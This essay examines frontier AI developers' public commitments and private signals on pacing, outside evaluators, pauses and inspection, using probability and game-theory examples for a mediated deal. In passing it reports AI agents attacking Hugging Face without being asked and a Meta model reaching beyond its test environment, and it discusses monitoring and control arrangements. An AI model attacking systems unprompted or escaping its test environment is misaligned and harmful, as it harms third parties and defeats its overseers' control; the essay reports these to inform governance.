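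Keeping records conflicts most directly with secrecy. A complete record could show a court that the developers discussed only safety, but it would also preserve every position they wanted to hide. Destroying records of the offers looks suspicious, and could be unlawful if the developers expect a lawsuit or an investigation. A court could order them to hand the records over despite a confidentiality agreement.

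As a compromise, the developers could publish the procedure and the result, and give regulators the program that compares the offers. Each developer's outside lawyers could keep an encrypted copy of its offer, which a court could order them to open. This would hide the offers from rivals until then, but a developer that fears a lawsuit more than a leak might still refuse to write down its real limit.

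## What developers have already shown they would accept

A developer that refuses to write down its real limit for a mediator may still have revealed part of it publicly. Frontier developers have published conditional promises, signed joint texts, negotiated contracts and delayed models. How much any of these actions reveals about a company's private position depends on what the company gave up to take it.

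Anthropic's postponed training run and OpenAI's suspended one are better evidence that the companies would accept a joint limit on pace than anything their chief executives have written. An example with invented percentages shows why. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is as likely as not to accept such a limit. If 90% of willing developers and 80% of unwilling ones would praise pacing in public, hearing the praise raises the chance that the developer is willing from 50% to only 53%. If 60% of willing developers but only 20% of unwilling ones would delay a model for six weeks, seeing the delay raises that chance from 50% to 75%.

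A developer that waits 14 days alone, as Anthropic does, should also accept a joint wait of at least 14 days, because the delay would hurt it less if its rivals waited too. This inference isn't certain, because Anthropic can drop its own experiment whenever it likes, and a joint deal would take that freedom away. Anthropic might also lose a recruiting advantage, since a practice that every company shared would no longer attract people to Anthropic in particular. Amodei writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down.

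### Conditions in the companies' own policies

The oldest conditional promise is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI promised to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project and start helping it if that project came close to building human-level AI first. The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years. But it names no rivals, and OpenAI decides which projects share its values. There is no public sign that the company has applied the clause.

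Later clauses mostly allow a company to do less if its rivals do. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, has allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

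Anthropic had added such a condition before either of them. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, it promised to pause training if its models' dangerous capabilities outpaced its safeguards. In a footnote to the October 2024 version, it added that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures. The February 2026 revision separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and some of the most demanding safeguards are now only recommendations.

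All three companies' formal policies reserve the right to do less if others do less, which hints that they would do more if others did more. The companies have thus described themselves as something like the conditional contributors in the public-goods experiments. But a company gives up nothing by writing such a clause and gains an excuse to lower its standards, so the clauses are weak evidence of how much it would accept.

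In June 2026 Anthropic stated the condition more hopefully, writing that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* reports that the company wanted a system for checking that rivals had stopped, so that nobody could use a joint slowdown to get ahead in secret. Anthropic said its research institute would help build that system but gave no details. The June text specified an action and a condition but, unlike the seven-part offer described earlier, did not specify companies, a level, a duration or an exit.

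OpenAI had taken a different position the day before, arguing that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments had to set the rules. Less than six months later, Altman and Brockman were asking developers to agree on limits. A mediator should therefore be wary of relying on any statement more than a few months old.

Google's clearest conditional statement on a pause came from Hassabis at Davos in January 2026. When an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country took part, he said he thought so. That condition is so demanding that he could agree at almost no risk.

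### Which parts of Amodei's plan his rivals endorsed

Amodei published the first of his two essays on pacing on 12 September 2026. Two developments had persuaded him that the industry had to slow down. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this alone.
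2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

His rivals' replies were warm and mostly short. Altman agreed on the need for pacing, called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised OpenAI would have them too, according to the Associated Press. He also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Hassabis also expressed support, Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

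Musk's position later became less clear. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, since a company can use a model for AI research without releasing it. A mediator who recorded both men as favouring "pacing" would have missed this difference. The mediator could clarify Musk's position by asking him whether xAI would stop using a new model internally for 30 days.

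The political scientist Dave Karpf doubts that Amodei should have much say in the matter. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A joint slowdown could suit the leader by making it harder to overtake. Amodei argues that developers can coordinate their pacing without losing their commercial advantage. His support for the second step is therefore weaker evidence than his commitment to the first, which Anthropic began to carry out before it had a deal with anyone.

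### What the promise of outside evaluators became

Evaluators are the only part of the plan that two rival developers have both started to put into practice, so their contracts show what "employee-like access" means in legal terms.

Anthropic agreed to give six METR staff access similar to that of its own risk-assessment team. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* lists user data, legal matters and model architecture as exceptions. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission, but Anthropic can ask it to redact information in predefined categories.

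Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer. Anthropic has acknowledged that the rules on access, reporting and funding are not yet settled.

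In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, these organisations can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will look for models that might secretly work against their developer. OpenAI linked these agreements to its promises at the White House, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California sued OpenAI at about the same time over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control of its AI, so the company also had a good reason to look careful.

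These agreements take up researchers' time and expose secrets, so they are much better evidence of what developers would accept than a post on social media. They also set a practical limit on the checking clause in a joint safety commitment. An evaluator who can't see a model's architecture could still count the days between the end of training and first use, but would find it harder to judge whether a new design had evaded a limit on capability.

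### What the second essay added

In his 30 November essay, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is the most specific term that any frontier developer's chief executive has put forward. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits over harm.

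A chief executive risks little by asking for a law while the president opposes new rules. But Anthropic also supported state laws that now bind it, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers to be more open about safety. That makes its support for regulation more credible, although those laws don't require it to slow down.

The second essay also seems to narrow the June pledge. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. It is unclear whether he would still object to a pause that China verifiably joined. thezvi asks him this, and suspects that he would oppose a full pause even then. Amodei could settle the question in a few minutes in a private session, if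 he were willing to answer.

Amodei and OpenAI also disagree on whether anyone should be able to block a model. In June, Amodei proposed compulsory testing modelled on aircraft regulation, with the government able to stop a release. In September, OpenAI called for international standards on measuring AI's role in AI research, supervising that work and reporting incidents. But it said the standards should not automatically become licences or a requirement for approval before release (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*). OpenAI would let each government decide how to use the standards. Anthropic and OpenAI could probably agree on a common test long before they agreed on what should happen to a model that failed it.

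### How far developers kept the Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Four more companies joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define in it the level at which it would consider risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level.

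Meta, xAI and a Chinese company have all agreed on paper to stop under some circumstances. But each company sets its own threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it, so its promise doesn't depend on what rivals do and gives them no way to check whether it is kept.

By late 2025 twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework, and none of the twelve was Chinese. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs just before the summit. xAI produced only a draft in time, missed its own May deadline for a final version and published one in August. Google already had a framework, but in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of the model's safety tests. Sixty British parliamentarians called this a breach of the Seoul commitments, but Google said it was honouring them.

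Developers have a mixed record of keeping their more demanding promises. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, as its policy required, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. Nine months later it withdrew its promise to pause. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling superhuman AI. It dissolved the team within a year, and people familiar with the team's work said the team had never received close to that share.

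Companies seem fairly reliable about publishing documents but less reliable about keeping promises that would constrain them, which they tend to revise as the constraints get closer to taking effect. This gives the developers in the earlier example a reason to prefer a twelve-month commitment with a notice period to an ambitious one with no end date. A company can quietly rewrite its own policy, but it would have to tell its partners if it left a joint commitment.

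In December 2024 seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. The commitments cover safety testing and transparency, among other things. They resemble those made in Seoul but do not include any agreement to slow down together.

### Talks between two or three companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models once, in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published what it found.

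In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed making it a legal obligation to stress-test each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported the talks in September. According to Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, each company would have had access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and neither would have kept data from the tests. Both companies already sell access to their commercial models, so neither would have had to reveal anything about its next one.

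It isn't clear what happened to the deal. On 22 September, Rai described the negotiations as continuing. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), published on an investors' website, reported that the companies had dropped the deal after reaching the contract stage. No announcement of a signed agreement had appeared by early December. If the deal did fail, the reason could have been antitrust advice, a dispute over wording or lack of time, so the failure would not prove that either company objected to testing.

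The planned standards body involves Google as well. Its proposed name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and it is modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The developers first wanted federal oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), but The Information reports that they now intend to proceed without it. That would make the body very different from FINRA, which is supervised by a federal agency and which brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. A developer could leave a purely voluntary body as soon as a rule hurt its interests.

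The body had not launched by early December, and its founders have published no rules. But The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the talks began before Amodei's September essay. The three companies were therefore already exploring common standards in private when the public could see only competition between them.

### One text in Washington and another in Paris

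On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump. Each company promised four layers of control: internal monitoring of its models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

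These terms do not limit the pace of development. The text, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums them up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

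CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House announced dates for carrying out the accord after a meeting on 3 December. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for their board committees to meet by then. These dates give outsiders something to check for the first time. Which auditors Meta and xAI choose, and what they let those auditors see, will be better evidence of their positions than their signatures were.

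The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. In the text, published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories say that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. They promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, shared information and early warnings. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists all the signatories, including six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth.

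Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed in Washington but not in Paris, while Microsoft signed only in Paris. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both texts. Since both include outside evaluation, a company's choice may have depended as much on the host as on the content.

In 2025 the EU published a code of practice to help developers comply with its AI Act. The chapter on safety and security includes external evaluation and reporting of serious incidents. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code, and xAI signed only that chapter. Google and xAI had therefore already accepted duties similar to some of those in the Paris Call, so they were not refusing outside evaluation or incident reporting as such when they stayed out of it in November. Meta refused to sign the code, citing legal uncertainty, and later stayed out of the Paris Call. But it did sign in Washington, and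 according to Mascellino it has disclosed an incident in which one of its models reached beyond its test environment.

### Who accepts what

The table combines the statements, signatures and actions up to early December 2026. "No public offer" means only that a company has not made an offer publicly.

| Commitment | Who has accepted it | Conditions and limits | Who has refused or made no public offer |
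|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, by contract; Google, Meta and xAI, by signing the accord | Companies choose the evaluators and withhold some information | Chinese developers: no public offer of similar access |
| Shared testing | OpenAI and Anthropic, once, in 2025; both are planning a standards body with Google | Released models only; the body has no published rules | Meta, xAI and Chinese developers: no public offer to test one another's models |
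| Incident reports | Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, in the EU code and the Paris Call; Google and xAI, in the EU code | Under the code, reports go to regulators, not rivals | Meta refused the code; Chinese developers: no public offer to report to foreign rivals |
| Limits on pace | Anthropic and OpenAI, in principle; Hassabis has expressed support | Rivals must join; Anthropic wants government help with some limits; no agreed unit or level | Musk supports pacing but expects research to continue; Meta and Chinese developers: no company offer |
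| A pause | Anthropic, in June 2026, if others verifiably paused; Hassabis, if everyone joined; Seoul signatories, if they can't control a model's risks | Anthropic's offer named no parties or duration; Seoul signatories set their own thresholds | Amodei now rejects a general pause; OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers: no public offer of a joint one |

Companies have accepted the commitments near the top of the table through contracts and signatures, but support for those at the bottom consists mostly of statements. The disagreement over perplexity alone would keep OpenAI and Anthropic from signing a limit on pace now. Meta's position is particularly hard to judge because its senior figures have said different things in public.

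Chinese developers appear mostly in the last column, but this is weak evidence that they would refuse. Amodei's plan combines an offer of cooperation with tighter controls on the chips that Chinese companies can buy. A Chinese developer could reasonably see that as a request to slow down while it is behind and to stay behind. Alberto quotes the state newspaper *Global Times*, which accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance. Chinese companies may also be reluctant to contradict their government's line in public, and their private positions could be more or less flexible than their public ones.

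### Why the joint texts are so weak

Developers may have signed weak texts because they agree on very little. Alternatively, a public negotiation with a government may produce only terms that the least willing participant can accept, even if some others would go much further.

Arithmetic makes the second explanation plausible. Suppose each company has an 80% chance of accepting a clause, independently of the others. Two companies would both accept it 64% of the time, but six would all accept it only 26% of the time. A clause could therefore be missing from the accord even though most signatories would have accepted it.

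The host can also keep a clause out. Trump had rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown before the companies arrived at the White House, so the accord had little chance of including a limit on pace, even if the companies wanted one. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given evaluators more access than the accord requires and have since proposed limits on capability or speed. At least these two would accept more than the accord contains.

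But some disagreements remain when each company speaks for itself. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block a release, and OpenAI resists automatic licensing. Musk doubts that research will slow. Even in private talks between just the two of them, with lawyers present, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed testing only models already on sale. A different format for the White House meeting would not have removed these differences.

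A third text, published on 4 December, came out of private talks. King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, then facilitated further confidential talks, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped develop the resulting principles. Under the principles, AI should serve people and the environment, its benefits should be shared fairly, and humans should remain responsible for the most important decisions. The principles also include prudence at the frontier but don't prescribe any system of regulation.

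The Dumfries House Principles came out of confidential, facilitated talks, but they are weaker than the other two texts, with no auditors and no dates. This suggests that publicity was not the only thing weakening those texts. Confidentiality and a facilitator were evidently not enough to produce firm terms. However, the talks were a weak test of private sessions, because the organisers set out to write broad principles for a public launch, and no published account suggests that the facilitators met each company alone or asked any of them how many days it would wait.

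The two explanations probably apply to different commitments. Agreement on a pause, or on who could block a release, does seem narrow. Anthropic and OpenAI have each gone further on evaluators and some form of pacing alone than in any text they signed together, and Google may be willing to do the same. Asking these three companies confidentially about a specific number of days would reveal more about how much they agree on evaluators and pacing than another public declaration would.

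## What a yes or a no would show about a deal

A confidential round may end in a single word, and it is easy to read too much into it. In the earlier sealed-bid example, where A offered C computing power for extra testing, some amount suited both developers in 1/2 of cases, but their shading meant that the mediator found a deal in only 9/32. The mediator therefore reported "no" in 23/32 of cases, and in 16/32 − 9/32 = 7/32 of cases a deal had been possible. After a "no", the chance that a zone of agreement existed is

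(7/32) ÷ (23/32) = 7/23, or about 30%.

A "no" should lower A's estimate only from 50% to 30%. But the missed deals would have gained A and C only about 0.12 between them on average, on the example's scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.5 for the deals the mediator found.

How likely a deal is after a "no" also depends on how likely it seemed beforehand. Suppose a round finds 9 in every 16 possible deals and never reports one that doesn't exist. An organiser who thought it 80% likely that a deal was possible should still think it 64% likely after a "no". An organiser who began at 20% should drop to 10%. Organisers should write down their estimate before the round, since afterwards they may persuade themselves that they expected the result.

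### Four claims behind a "yes"

The bids in that example were binding, so a "yes" was a deal. If offers aren't binding, a developer can say yes to something it would never sign.

Suppose A would sign a text and wants to know whether C would too. The rates here are assumed for illustration. Before the round, there is a 40% chance that C would sign. If it would, it says yes 90% of the time. If it wouldn't, it still says yes half the time. C says yes in 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 66% of cases, but only 36% are cases where it says yes and would sign. Hearing "yes" therefore raises the chance that C would sign from 40% to 36/66, or 55%. If C had to risk a deposit, and this cut false yeses from 50% to 10%, the chance would be 36/42, or 86%.

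Signing is only one of four things that people may take a "yes" to show.

| Claim | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The stated terms overlap | Proof that everyone answered about the same text, in the same units |
| The developers would sign | Approval from boards and lawyers, and a cost for backing out |
| They would comply | Inspection, and a record of keeping promises under pressure |
| The deal would reduce risk | Evidence that it slows the dangerous work and doesn't move it elsewhere |

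Public endorsements show how much the first two claims can differ. Aditya Sinha, a public policy specialist, writes in The New Indian Express that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called President Trump in August 2026 and stopped a proposed self-regulatory body. The next month Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, endorsed Amodei's essay. Sinha notes that none of the three rival chief executives who endorsed it named a rate, so their support required no sacrifice.

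Compliance may depend on events after the signing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice costs 1 and moves the player 1 step forward, while an unsafe one costs nothing and moves the player 1.5 steps. The prize is 100 for winning the race and 4 for a single round. Falling behind led players to take more risks. A developer that signs while level with its rivals may be less willing to comply if it has fallen behind six months later.

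The usual reason to keep a promise to a rival is that the rival can retaliate. *Why I Think Pause Is Impossible* argues that this reason disappears if the first company to build superintelligence wins for good, because nobody could then punish it. This is a strong objection to a long pause shortly before superintelligence. It is a weaker objection to a 30-day wait, because cheating would usually gain a company a few weeks' lead and its rivals could still respond.

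The White House accord leaves a lot of doubt about whether signatories are complying. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor or single testing method. Two signatories could each satisfy their own auditor while doing quite different things.

Even a deal that everyone keeps might not reduce risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower about six months behind. In one version, only the leader delays using its new AI models for research, much as Anthropic now does for 14 days. This lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one, because it slows the leader late in the race, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability. The numbers are illustrative, but they are a reason to check who remains outside a deal before treating a yes as good news.

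A company can also continue some work without breaking its promise. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research has continued during Anthropic's six-week postponement and will make up for part of the delay.

### "No", or "not without inspection"

C might refuse a 30-day wait only because it can't tell whether A would be waiting too. An organiser can find this out by asking about the same text twice, once with inspection and once without. If C accepts only the version with inspection, the developers know to work on inspection next. If C refuses both, the lack of inspection is not the main obstacle.

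The question has to describe the inspectors' powers in detail. Otherwise C may be saying yes to a system that nobody knows how to build. People disagree about whether anyone could build one today.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that human inspectors would be enough. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. Companies already keep most of these records. The inspectors could start by checking whether the jobs that used the most computing power were capabilities research. Other industries offer precedents. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

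Scher lists 28 ways to check limits on AI research, including resident auditors, but warns that some are not ready to use. Small experiments are a particular problem. About half of the new methods behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work that needed less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, and Scher considers a cluster that small effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a company would eventually have to test them at a scale inspectors could notice.

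Even large-scale work is hard to identify from outside a company. Sinha observes that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks just like one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. The 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. The later SALT agreements limited missiles, which satellites could count, but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement that way.

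Inside access helps an evaluator measure how much AI is speeding up a developer's work, but the measurement is still imprecise. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave the evaluator internal data and interviews with staff over about 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main estimate, that capability scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration, so an outsider relying on that report would have been misled.

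If A and C had agreed to improve no more than twice as fast as before, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic had kept the promise, because the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below 2. Such promises may also be getting harder to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming more difficult to measure.

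Rivals would see even less than the evaluator. METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions on the grounds that the details could show other companies how to go faster, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The redactions suggest that developers value their secrets more highly than AI Frontiers does, which thinks that wide access would do companies little harm because governments can steal those secrets anyway.

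Evaluators could check a wait measured in days much more easily than a rate. But a rule that is easy to check may have little to do with the danger. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites interviews with 25 AI researchers, one of whom said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it tracks the risk of runaway improvement. A 30-day wait, for example, would still let a company make larger gains during the other eleven months.

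Developers could combine a wait with broader measures. Anthropic has proposed three in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. At first, evaluators could report these without enforcing limits on them. A round held now should probably cover the wait, which evaluators can already check, and leave out a cap on the rate until they can measure the rate better.

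### When only mistrust stands in the way

Inspection won't lead developers to pause voluntarily if they would rather race even when sure their rivals would stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, models two countries competing to build superintelligence. Each chooses to race or to pause for safety. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which would harm both countries. This risk is zero if the winner paused.

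Suppose a safe victory is worth 100 points and a safe defeat is worth 0. Two equally capable countries each win half the time if they make the same choice, but with the model's lower setting for technological uncertainty, a country that races beats one that pauses 82% of the time. If the penalty for losing control is 300 points, racing against a rival that pauses is worth 0.82 × (0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 300), or about 33 points, while pausing as well is worth 50. The table gives one country's expected points for three different penalties.

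| Cost of losing control | If the rival pauses | If the rival races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Pause 50, race 57 | Pause 6, race 28 | Both race |
| 300 | Pause 50, race 33 | Pause −19, race −3 | Each copies what it expects of the other |
| 1,000 | Pause 50, race −53 | Pause −104, race −108 | Both pause |

The preprint's formulas put the boundaries at about 160 and 890 points. Below 160, both countries race, although both would be better off if they paused. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, so a confidential round would help only if someone could enforce the deal. Above 890, each country would pause whatever the other did, so they would hardly need a deal. Between 160 and 890, the countries are in an assurance game, which Roussel and colleagues call "Trust", and only mistrust prevents a pause.

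The model also gives how much trust a country needs in its rival before pausing. At a cost of 300 points, a country should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 48% likely to do so. At 200 points, the threshold is 79%.

Given these thresholds, a non-binding "yes" may achieve little. Suppose A and C face the same payoffs, and a developer that signs keeps its word 80% of the time without inspection and 95% with it.

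| What A knows | Chance that C signs and complies |
|---|---|
| Nothing from a round | 40% × 80% = 32% |
| C said yes, at no cost | 55% × 80% = 44% |
| C said yes and risked a deposit | 86% × 80% = 69% |
| The same, with inspection | 86% × 95% = 81% |

A "yes" without a deposit would leave A racing at either cost. Adding the deposit is enough to stop A racing when the cost is 300 points, but at 200 A needs inspection as well. Asking developers for their positions therefore helps most when only mistrust divides them and their answers come with some assurance.

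Suppose one country has a large lead, so that it would win 82% of the time if both countries made the same choice, and losing control again costs 300 points. The leader would then pause even if the follower raced, and the follower would race even if the leader paused. Sinha thinks Amodei's September essay assumes this situation, and argues that the follower will stop only when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. But under the formulas, the follower would also prefer to pause if the leader shared enough of its gains to make a safe defeat worth 30 points. A mediator could ask a trailing developer what share of the benefits would change its answer.

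The model has only two players, who choose once and are countries rather than developers. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players would make a pause harder to sustain. A separate model described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* is consistent with this, since each firm in it spends a smaller share of its resources on safety as more firms enter. A company might also count only its own losses from a catastrophe, which would push it towards the top row of the first table. If it thought the risk very low, it might even prefer a race to a joint pause, a possibility raised in the discussion of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, and then no zone of agreement would exist.

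In *The Selfish Moratorium*, the Leuven group treats it as a separate question whether the conditions for a moratorium currently hold. A mediator could gather some evidence by asking each developer whether it would wait alone, whether it would wait if it were certain that the others would, and whether it would sign a deal with penalties. A developer that says yes to all but the first question doesn't trust the others to wait, while one that says yes only to the deal with penalties needs enforcement.

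### How a round could do harm

A failed round could convince developers that a deal is hopeless. Some pessimism would be justified, since the chance in the sealed-bid example falls from 50% to 30%. But a failed round is most dangerous in the "Trust" case, where a round could also be most useful, because pessimism can itself cause a race there. A developer that stood to lose 300 points would pause if it was 50% sure of its rival, but not if its confidence fell to 40%.

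Organisers can reduce this danger by explaining the 30% figure beforehand, keeping a "no" confidential, and scheduling private sessions that automatically follow a "no". They could also begin with a modest question that the developers are likely to agree on. None of this would stop a disappointed participant from leaking the result. But developers that never ask may assume the worst about one another anyway, so the danger should be compared with the suspicion that already exists.

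If a round succeeds, companies could use the "yes" to argue that officials should wait before passing a law, or to put off precautions they would otherwise have taken alone. The best safeguard is a rule that if the developers haven't signed within, say, 60 days, the "yes" lapses and nobody may cite it. UA.News reports that Amodei himself says only legislation can secure wide compliance, so a provisional understanding among a few companies would give a legislature little reason to stop work. The risk is greater if the companies announce their "yes" publicly, because they then get the credit before they have given anything up.

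The answers can also go out of date. A new model may put a trailing developer in the lead, and an incident may make everyone more afraid. Amodei's support for pacing followed faster progress and the attack by OpenAI's agents. Developers can therefore become more or less willing to make a deal, and a "no" given before an incident is weak evidence of what they would accept after it.

In Gan's model, even an agreement that both sides keep can expire. Computing power continues to grow during a pause, so a country that cheats can catch up faster. The follower needs 12 months to catch a halted leader at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years, which leaves the leader less time to respond. More monitoring can make up for this until it costs more than the agreement is worth, which happens after 18.9 months in Gan's example. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to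 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the beginning.

Developers should therefore put an expiry date on every answer and agree in advance which events would justify asking again, such as a serious incident or a model that clearly outperforms the previous best. A fixed list would make it harder for a company to demand repeated rounds just to discover a rival's limit. Short-lived answers are still useful if developers have the text, inspectors and lawyers ready before they ask, so that they can sign while the answers are true.
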